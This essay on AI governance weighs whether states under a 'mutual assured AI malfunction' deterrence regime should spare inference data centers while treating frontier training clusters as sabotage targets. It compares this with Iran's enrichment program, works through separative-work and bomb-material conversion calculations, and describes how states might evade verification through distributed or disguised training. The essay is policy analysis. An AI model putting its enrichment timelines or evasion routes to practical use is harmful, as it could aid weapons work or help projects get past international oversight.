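The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before being attacked itself. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. Such a bid falls well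 short of the "armed attack" that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires for self-defense.

### Which sites would MAIM spare?

The 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang comes close to separating inference from training but doesn't make the separation a rule. They advise states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses, and hope that coordination through greater transparency will make attacks less likely on data centers that merely run consumer services. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage has leverage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on spies alone to decide whether a center is dangerous.

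They also recommend building large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would protect people who live or work near a target. It would not protect a hospital 500 kilometers away that uses the center's services, and distant users were the main civilian victims of the 2026 strikes.

In their September 2025 defense, Hendrycks and Khoja write even less about which sites to spare. They mention checks on the location of AI hardware and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and they tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky kinds of development. They do not propose exempting inference centers or discuss a center that does both training and inference.

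They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. Courts enforce laws that use words like "reasonable", and no state has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This is compatible with an exemption, even though a protected class needs a fairly exact boundary, because a government can specify what it will leave alone without specifying what would make it attack.

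*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarizes MAIM as a prediction of cyberattacks on foreign AI data centers, and possibly strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Strikes on energy infrastructure could undo an exemption for inference centers. If a power station supplies both a training cluster and a nearby inference center, destroying it shuts down the protected site too.

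### The case for the split

MAIM's authors supply some of the premises for protecting only inference. The remaining steps are a reconstruction, and the authors may not accept them.

1. A powerful state will probably try to stop a rival that is about to gain sole control of superintelligence. MAIM's authors argue this directly.
2. Some data centers have no part in such a bid. The authors imply this when they separate consumer services from destabilizing projects.
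3. Attacking those centers would harm many civilians and barely delay the bid. The outages of 2026 support the first half. The second half is reconstruction, and it is the most disputable claim in the argument.
4. Both sides could therefore promise to spare those centers without giving up the threat that matters to them. This is reconstruction too.
5. If sabotage happened anyway, the promise would help to keep the conflict small. No author cited here makes this argument.

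The fifth step is the main attraction for a government that expects sabotage. If a cyberattack disabled a Chinese training cluster while payments, hospitals and messaging kept working, China's leaders would be furious, but they could take time to decide on a response, and they would have evidence that the attacker had limited its aims. If the same attack also stopped payments across the country, they would be under immediate pressure to do the same to American banks. Zelensky justified Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers as a response in kind, so attacks on ordinary data centers have already led to more of them in one case.

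The damage from losing a training cluster is also easier to contain. An inference center holds its own copy of the model's weights, so it can keep running the model after the cluster that trained it is gone. Customers would have to wait for a better model, but a doctor who uses the current one could keep using it.

A threat limited to training clusters may also be more credible. A government would struggle to convince anyone that it would cut off another country's hospitals over a research project. Disabling one remote cluster would do less damage to its diplomatic relations. However, this could make sabotage more frequent, because leaders might attack a cluster they would have left alone if the only available attack had harmed millions of people. Whether shielding only inference centers reduces total harm depends on whether the benefits outweigh the harm from any additional attacks, and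 there have been no attacks on frontier clusters from which to judge.

### How far does the nuclear parallel go?

In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants but left the Bushehr power station alone. In a comparison with AI data centers, an inference center corresponds to Bushehr because it supplies a service to the public, and a frontier training cluster corresponds to the enrichment plant at Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja make the general comparison with Iran, but the matching of individual sites is inferred.

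A frontier cluster is more like an enrichment plant than a warhead plant, because it also produces models that companies later sell to civilian users such as schools and hospitals.

The nuclear parallel is weaker for inference centers than for training clusters. The attackers may have spared Bushehr because they feared a radiation disaster or because destroying it would hardly have delayed a bomb. Attacking an inference center poses no comparable danger. The second reason applies only if the center can't take over the training cluster's work, and AI chips can run experiments far more readily than a power reactor can enrich uranium.

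### A recursion runs on inference

A recursion poses a more basic problem for the split between inference centers and training clusters. Thousands of finished models do the research, and their work is inference. One agent reads the results of an experiment, another writes code for the next, and a third checks the code. The developer also needs training runs to test the ideas and build the next model.

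One of the proposal's co-authors made nearly this point while answering a different objection. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney objected that AI development has no clear red line. The co-author replied in a comment under the essay that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research is such a line, and called it an "application" of AI. The co-author added that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

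A rule that protected all inference would therefore protect much of what MAIM is supposed to deter. To avoid this, its drafters would have to protect inference for outside customers but exclude inference for a developer's own research. Even then, a developer could rent chips in a commercial center and run its research agents there as an ordinary customer.

The gap matters more if a recursion is fast. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. In that case, the rule could shield the project for the whole period in which an attack might have stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would give a state that saw research agents in a protected center time to warn the owner and withdraw protection.

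### After a rival finishes its model

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes does not forecast when AGI will arrive, but assumes for the analysis that it is imminent or already exists.

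Much of the press coverage concerned bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But Stokes makes a more cautious recommendation, that American policymakers hold an exercise to work out when and how they might act to keep China from building AGI. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, also reports Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

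The recommendation does not distinguish between data centers that train models and those that run them. Its wording, about stopping China from "developing" AGI, suggests research and training. But in one passage that Wilkins quotes, a "laggard state" might try to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or cyberattack. A state that already has such systems is running them, so such sabotage would reach inference centers.

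Stokes divides the competition for AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to achieving it, one alone has it, and both have it. Shielding inference centers but not training clusters makes sense in the first two phases, when a rival can still hope to prevent the system from existing. In the third, destroying the training cluster would achieve little because the owner can copy the finished weights to other sites. The rival would have to disable the centers where the model runs, steal the model, or accept its disadvantage. A government that feared the finished system enough to attack would then have the most reason to break its promise not to attack inference centers.

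Stokes gives one reason why fear might stay below that level. AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since its owner would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost and could sometimes fail. If power comes slowly, the rival has time to respond in other ways. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI technology if China develops it first. A successful theft would narrow the gap without damaging either kind of site.

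### Three alternatives to the split

States could instead protect every civilian data center, including commercial training clusters. This would be closer to the present law of war, which treats a commercial cluster as a civilian object if it has no military role or intended military use. It would also avoid the risk that a government reads a rule naming only inference centers as permission to attack other data centers. Drafters of the narrower rule could reduce that risk by stating that the general law still protects all other sites, much as it protects research reactors that Article 56 leaves out.

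A norm that protected every AI data center would require the governments most worried about superintelligence to give up the threat of force against it. Some would refuse, and others might sign and then break the rule in a crisis, as the attackers of Natanz disregarded the broad language about peaceful nuclear sites. States are more likely to keep a narrower promise that excludes frontier training clusters, because they would give up less by making it.

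States could instead write no exemption, because developers could hide training in protected facilities. Wildeford and Delaney don't discuss exemptions, but they observe that a developer that lost its training facilities could move the work to others, and might spread it across several sites. Protected inference centers would be an obvious destination.

Exempting inference centers could shorten the delay an attacker causes by destroying frontier clusters. As a rough example, suppose a country has 60 percent of its AI chips in frontier clusters and 40 percent in inference centers, and new deliveries double its total stock every year. If a rival destroys all the clusters but spares the inference centers, and the government assigns every surviving and newly delivered chip to frontier work, the country regains its former training capacity in about three months. If the rival also destroys the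 inference centers, recovery takes about eight months.

The example favors the defender because it assumes that any chip can do either job, that switching takes no time and that deliveries continue during a conflict. The defender would also have to take AI services away from its own hospitals and businesses, causing the disruption the attacker had promised not to cause. Even so, the objection shows that an unconditional exemption would be a mistake. Protection should end when a center takes over frontier work, so the rule depends on how fast a center can switch and how soon anyone would notice. The objection does not justify attacking every inference center from the start, which in the example would gain the attacker five extra months but harm everyone who relies on those centers.

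The third alternative is to reject sabotage of AI projects altogether. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that MAIM would work:

- AI improves gradually, so a developer can move forward in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.
- Rivals may be unable to see how capable a system is, especially if the developer conceals its data centers.
- An attack may fail, or the developer may rebuild.
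- The threat may not be credible, because the victim could escalate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

They sketch another strategy, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and commits to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines.

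Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, add that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a state that halts its program to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because it pushes the rival toward less dangerous methods and reveals the rival's intentions. They also say that poor visibility and the risk of escalation come from the race for superintelligence, and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

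That last reply is fair, but it doesn't show that planned sabotage reduces the risk. Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI attacks are hard to attribute, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. That answer doesn't work for the other half of the split, the promise to spare inference centers. If a hospital network fails and no one can identify the attacker, no one can tell which state broke the promise, and an innocent government may face retaliation.

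Governments that reject sabotage have no need to leave training clusters exposed, so protecting all AI data centers is the more consistent policy for them. They could still accept a narrower rule to limit the damage if other states don't share their view.

### What each side would gain

The United States leads in frontier AI, so it has the most to lose from a rule that leaves training clusters exposed. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says they have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of computing power. If so, American clusters are the main source of the American lead, and Washington would be reluctant to sign a rule that seemed to make them legitimate targets. But the United States would benefit from safer inference centers, since American companies run AI services for customers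 around the world.

China's position is almost the reverse because, as the follower, it gains more from being able to threaten the leader's training. It may also depend less on frontier clusters for what it wants from AI. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that cares more about using existing models would get much of what it wants if its inference centers were protected.

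However, a country short of chips has a strong reason to use the same chips to serve customers by day and run experiments at night. If Anthropic is right that China is short of chips, fewer Chinese centers might qualify for protection under a strict rule, and China would press for a looser one. The United States would suspect China of wanting the looser rule to hide research.

These interests could change. Stokes's proposed exercise has the United States acting to stop China, which would matter most if China were about to take the lead. The United States might then want to keep the threat against training clusters, and China might want universal protection. Since neither government can be sure whether it will be ahead in five years, both have some reason to accept a rule that would be tolerable whether they were ahead or behind.

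Countries that host or use foreign data centers would gain more clearly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to impose costs on a rival. The host would suffer the physical damage, though it may have little say over what the owner trains. If the norm covered only inference centers, a Gulf state could lower its risk by accepting no other kind, provided its neighbors trusted that the centers were used only for inference. Such a rule would also have helped the people in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan who lost taxi and delivery apps when Ukraine hit Yandex, even though their countries did not host the site.

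States with weak AI programs have less to offer in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. Russia would give up little by leaving frontier clusters exposed, but it would have to stop the kind of attacks on ordinary data centers that it was carrying out in Ukraine in September 2026.

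According to CNAS, the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where the two countries could discuss shielding inference centers. Wildeford and Delaney expect American critics to portray any bargain made under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. Parallel statements would be easier than a treaty that explicitly protected inference centers but not training clusters. Each government could promise not to attack the other's public AI services, without mentioning training.

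## How quickly could a permitted site turn to the feared use?

A plant that fuels one large power reactor could in theory enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about a week, if it started from fuel it had already made. An inference center with 100,000 AI chips could finish a very large training run in about a month, if the links between its chips were fast enough. It could start running AI agents on AI research almost immediately, because running them is ordinary inference. These times determine how much warning other governments would have if a protected site changed its use.

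### How the IAEA estimates conversion time

Nuclear inspectors already plan around this problem. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. Its estimates depend on the starting material:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
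| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly.

Conversion time, defined broadly as the time a site in permitted use would need to produce the result others fear, also applies outside the nuclear field. For an enrichment plant, that result is bomb-grade uranium. For an inference center, it could be a new frontier model or the research that leads to one.

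### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

An enrichment plant sorts two kinds of uranium atom that differ in mass by about 1 percent. Engineers measure the sorting in separative work units. The number of units depends on the amounts of uranium and on how much the plant changes the concentrations of the two kinds of atom, but not on the type of machine. In *Another Dirac*, Bernstein (2010) traces the theory behind this measure to an unpublished paper that the physicist Paul Dirac apparently wrote in 1941, when Britain was starting work on a bomb.

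The calculation uses a value function, in which x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. A plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass T of depleted leftovers, called tails. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

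Work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, takes about 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails at 0.3 percent. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869, or about 193 units.

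Now suppose the plant first makes reactor fuel at 3.67 percent, the limit Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. One kilogram of bomb material requires about 30 kilograms of this fuel. Making the fuel takes 140.5 units and enriching it the rest of the way takes another 52.4, so 73 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. This split assumes that the second stage's tails come out at 0.711 percent, which lets the plant feed them back in as natural uranium.

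A plant that enriches uranium to 3.67 percent uranium-235 has already removed most of the atoms it would need to remove to reach 90 percent. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, the plant has to remove about 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 percent, but only about 185 more to reach 90 percent.

The physicist John Holdren gets similar results from slightly different assumptions. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, he calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent, and that enriching it to 60 percent takes 97 percent of that work.

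A fuel plant also has far more capacity than a bomb program needs. A large power reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of 5 percent fuel a year, which takes 146,000 units of enrichment work to produce. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply that. A gun-type bomb, the simplest design, needs roughly 50 kilograms of 93 percent uranium. On Holdren's figures, the same plant could produce that from natural uranium in about 25 days. If it started from its own fuel, it would need about 2,900 units of enrichment work, or one week's operation, and would use 5 percent of a year's fuel output.

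An enrichment plant can also be too small to be much use for electricity but large enough for weapons. Holdren reports estimates that before June 2025 Iran could perform 60,000 to 100,000 units of enrichment work a year. This was too little to fuel the reactor at Bushehr, but even the lower figure would in theory have been enough for about six gun-type bombs a year.

Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent at declared plants, so a plant's original design is not a firm barrier to weapons use. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, nevertheless says in *Uranium Enrichment* that uranium for weapons has to come from plants specially designed to reach at least 90 percent. An operator with a fuel plant would have to reconnect the centrifuges or pass the uranium through them several times, and the one-week figure leaves out this delay.

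### What inspection adds

Inspection can reveal conversion sooner, though it doesn't slow it. The IAEA uses conversion times to decide how quickly its inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of material, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying. A government that wanted to use a fuel plant to make bomb material would have to do so in front of inspectors and cameras or shut them out, and either would be a warning.

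Neither the timing nor the detection is guaranteed. NPEC notes that the agency accepted numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. At a large plant with plenty of fuel in store, an inspector who came once a month could arrive after the enrichment was finished. Holdren cites estimates that building a weapon takes between a month and a year once the material is ready, so there would probably still be some time left.

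A stockpile of more highly enriched uranium reduces the warning further. Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent before the 2025 strikes. Holdren calculates that enriching enough of it to 93 percent for one implosion bomb, a design that needs less material, would take only 110 to 140 units. Iran had 20,000 or more centrifuges, and about 150 of its newest could do that in a month. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* warns that such a stockpile lets secret enrichment sites be smaller and easier to hide.

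Rivals can fear a fuel plant even while its owner obeys every rule, because each month of permitted work adds to a stock of uranium that has already had most of the enrichment a bomb requires. Limits on the enrichment level and the size of the stock lengthen the time the owner would need to turn the plant to weapons use. Inspection makes those limits credible and gives other governments a chance to react if the owner breaks them.

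### How long 100,000 chips would take

The corresponding calculation for AI counts arithmetic operations. Suppose a center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 at the precision commonly used for training. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

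At that rate the center passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

Governments have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models need extra attention. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on any data center cluster that had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10^20 operations per second, which is exactly the theoretical speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law passed later that year used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

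None of these laws prohibited training above the threshold, and nothing physical happens to a model when its training passes that point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, as only sometimes a proxy for risk. By contrast, the physics of a chain reaction determines roughly how much bomb-grade uranium a weapon needs.

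The conversion time for a fixed number of operations also falls as chips and clusters improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, rates Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100 in the documentation behind its chip estimates, so about 40,000 GB200s would match the example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates that at the end of 2025 an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would pass 10^26 operations in about six days.

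A month of training at one center is therefore no longer enough to match the largest projects. A rival would worry less about a training run of 10^26 operations than about a model better than any now in use. That standard rises as the leading developers expand, so a protected center would need more time or more chips to meet it.

### What the center would have to change

The chips themselves can usually do both jobs. What the operator may have to change is the network between them.

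When a cluster trains a large model, many copies of the model work through different parts of the data. After each step, the copies combine their corrections to the weights so they all continue from the same version. If the model has a trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, every copy produces two terabytes of corrections at each step. A thousand-word answer to a customer takes only a few kilobytes, and the copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with one another.

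An operator that planned only for inference could therefore save money on the connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. Such a center could answer text requests efficiently but could not train a large model well. To do so, the operator would first have to install a fast network, which would probably take longer than the training run in the example. But many centers already have good connections, at least within each rack, because cloud companies buy similar equipment for inference and training.

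Training may still be possible with slower links, but it takes longer. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and links between chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that it reaches only 15 to 35 percent utilization in pre-training. At 15 percent, the 29-day run in the example would take 77 days.

Training also needs more memory per model. A common method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. Answering requests takes only one or two bytes per weight, plus space for each conversation. For a trillion-weight model, that means about 16 terabytes during training, or 200 H100s at 80 gigabytes each, and one or two terabytes afterward, or 13 to 25 H100s. A center with 100,000 chips has more than enough total memory for training, provided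 the network can divide the load.

Software and data are smaller obstacles for an experienced developer. It already has programs that coordinate the chips, save progress and restart after a failure, though its engineers would have to tune them to the new site. Twenty trillion tokens, the word fragments a model learns from, would take up about 80 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second line could deliver them in under two hours.

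A company's lack of control over rented chips may slow it more. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run some OpenAI and Anthropic models for their own customers, and that the developers may be unable to reassign the chips that run them to research. This would matter less in a national emergency, when a government could order the cloud company to cooperate.

Unlike fuel plants, inference centers don't accumulate a half-finished product, since answering a million legal questions brings a center no closer to its next model. But the center already holds a finished model's weights, and a developer can continue training from them. California's law adds the operations used in this later training to those of the original run. If the original run took 7 × 10^25 operations, the center in the example would bring the total past 10^26 after only nine more days. The new model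 might still be only slightly better than the old one.

### Where developers spend their computing

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for a small part of AI computing. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. They estimate 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, data generation, basic research and models that the companies never released.

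These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. The sample includes only three companies, so the figures are a rough guide to the rest of the industry.

AI companies use computing to run models for customers (inference) as well as for research and development. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research and development half, they used only about 5 percent of the company's computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop models and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

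A rule that excluded only centers doing final training runs would protect most of the computing that contributes to new models, but one that excluded all research would have to apply to sites where experiments and customer services share chips.

### Is training the right thing to fear?

Training now includes a lot of inference. After pre-training, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the system adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. In a programming task, the model may write hundreds of lines of code and run tests before it gets a single score. Denain and Wu call this training "inference-heavy" and assume it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training.

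A developer can have one site run the model on practice problems and send the scored answers to a smaller cluster elsewhere, which uses them to update the weights. The first site needs new weights from time to time, but it doesn't have to exchange corrections at every step. A data center that serves customers could do the first site's work with few physical changes.

A model's outputs are also used to train other models, sometimes without its owner's consent. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. The chips that produced those answers were running inference, which is what a protected inference center is supposed to do.

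The clearest recent demonstration of what inference alone can achieve is from September 2026, when an internal OpenAI system produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the solution with a computer-checkable proof and notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports the company's claim that 10,000 of its agents did the work in 88 hours. If every agent ran for the whole time, they did a century of work in less than four days.

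Those agents used a model that OpenAI had already trained, so the chips did not need to do a new pre-training run. Satellite images would have shown no new building. Ten thousand agents is also a small fleet by current standards. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running frontier models at once. Ten thousand agents would use at most about 0.03 percent of that capacity.

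An agent can check a mathematical proof with a modest amount of computing, but to find out whether a new AI training method works, it usually has to train a model. Since experiments already take much of developers' research computing, a larger number of agents could run short of chips for testing their ideas. But many experiments are small enough to run in a data center that could not handle a frontier training run.

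Companies are openly pursuing this kind of research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz examines the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the company's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This shows what Anthropic intends, but it doesn't show that its models can yet do the research without people.

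Switching a site to research by AI agents can take almost no time. The same agent, running on the same chips with the same weights, can write code for a bank in the morning and for an AI experiment in the afternoon.

### Do the largest runs still need one big cluster?

A good argument for the split between training and inference is that a developer that wants a much stronger model still has to train it, however much research agents do. The quickest way to do that is to put a very large number of chips on a fast network. Scher and Thiergart expect that as long as no agreement restricts frontier development, the largest runs will probably take place in a few large data centers. These clusters are expensive and slow to build. If the norm excluded them, a rival could still threaten an important step toward the next model.

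The weakness is that developers choose a single cluster for efficiency and could instead train one model across several sites, which is called distributed training. Some methods let each site take many training steps before exchanging corrections with the others, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centers in 2023, though a fast private network connected them.

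Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. With the chips from the earlier example, one such site would need about 19 months to pass 10^26 operations. Twenty sites, with 100,000 chips in total, would need about 29 days, or about 58 if long-distance coordination halved their utilization from 40 to 20 percent.

Doubling the time would be a serious handicap in an open race, and a distributed run is also harder to manage, but a government that expects an attack may accept these drawbacks. Scher and Thiergart predict that states would turn to highly distributed training to evade a ban on large runs. A norm that left only frontier clusters exposed would give developers a similar reason to spread their training among protected sites.

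There would be many sites to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is in centers that might qualify for protection.

The reply is therefore strongest for pre-training at the frontier, where a single large cluster still saves months and a center without a fast network cannot easily replace it. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, most of which can run at separate sites, and it does not apply to research by AI agents. A limit on the network between chips could lengthen the time needed to convert a protected center to pre-training, much as a cap on enrichment does for a fuel plant, but it would not stop the center's agents from designing the next model.

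## Can an outside inspector tell training from inference?

An outside inspector can tell training from inference on a single chip running ordinary workloads. Experiments in 2026 separated the two with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, but the largest used eight chips at a time, and the one study of a whole data center's power draw relied on simulated data. To certify a rival state's inference centers, an inspector would also have to look for undeclared sites, watch the declared ones continuously and decide what to do about false alarms.

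### What the inspector would have to establish

An inspector would need to know that the state has declared all its large AI sites, and that each declared inference center does only inference, both during the visit and afterward. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) uses the arms-control terms "completeness" for the search for undeclared chips and "correctness" for the check on declared ones. A state could pass every check at its protected centers and still train a model at a site it never declared.

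Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check a state's claims: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but they fail if everyone who knows about a violation stays loyal and lies well. The technical methods could be more dependable, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers solve many open problems.

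Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of individual methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Method | What it could show | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
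| Watching the site's entrances | Whether chips enter or leave | High | Under 2 years |
| Reading the operator's code | What the chips are running | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Limiting the network between groups of chips | That the site cannot efficiently join a large training run | High | 1–2 years |
| Classifying work by power draw alone | Whether the chips are training | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Comparing signals with recordings of approved work | Whether the chips are still doing approved work | High | Under 2 years |
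| Re-running samples of declared training | Whether that training took place as declared | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to the chips | What the chips compute | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. In November 2024, they reported that the comparison with approved recordings was less than two years away. Two years later, a researcher tested that method on one chip.

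### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can find the largest sites. Parshall puts the threshold for detection at about 10 megawatts of electricity. A single site that trained a model with 10^27 operations in two years would need roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draw about 32 megawatts, well above that threshold. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but they probably cannot show whether it is an AI data center or an ordinary one, and they do not show whether its chips are training.

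Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its data center. This works best for new chips. Companies have already installed millions without a central register, and inspectors would have to find those through declarations, sales records and intelligence.

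Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers a group of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. The servers would use about 1 kilowatt per chip, and cooling would add about 60 percent. The total would be 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes use. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but few draw power steadily, because most businesses close at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had nearly constant demand. Inspectors could visit the buildings with such steady demand.

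Utilities already search for hidden loads this way. BC Hydro, in Canada, compared the power entering its local lines with the total on its customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates each grower used about as much power as 16 AI chips.

Meter data cannot clear every building, however. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would still have to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency makes now. These figures come from the United States, where the government could order utilities to cooperate. A foreign inspector would need the rival state to hand over its electricity records and would have to trust that those records were accurate.

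### Inspecting a declared center

At a declared center, inspectors could count the chips, check their identity numbers, and install cameras and monitors at the entrances. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to continuous monitoring of this kind in the START treaty on nuclear weapons. These measures would show how much computing the center could do, but not whether it was doing training or inference, since the same chips can run both.

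The most direct way for an inspector to tell training from inference is to read the code. This needs little new technology, but the code could reveal how the company builds its models, which a government might regard as one of its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that access and technology can substitute for each other, so a state that lets inspectors see more can do without sensors that nobody has built yet.

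Network traffic reveals less about an operator's work than its code does. Training moves far more data between groups of chips than answering text requests does, and inspectors could install devices that record this traffic. They could also require the operator to keep the links between groups too slow for efficient training, an option Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising. Inspectors could check the cabling with just cameras and visits, without seeing the code.

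A network limit burdens honest operators, because a center with very slow links might be able to serve text but not images or video. The limit also becomes less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections.

### Why training shows up in power draw

During inference, a model passes data forward through its layers to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as running inference on it.

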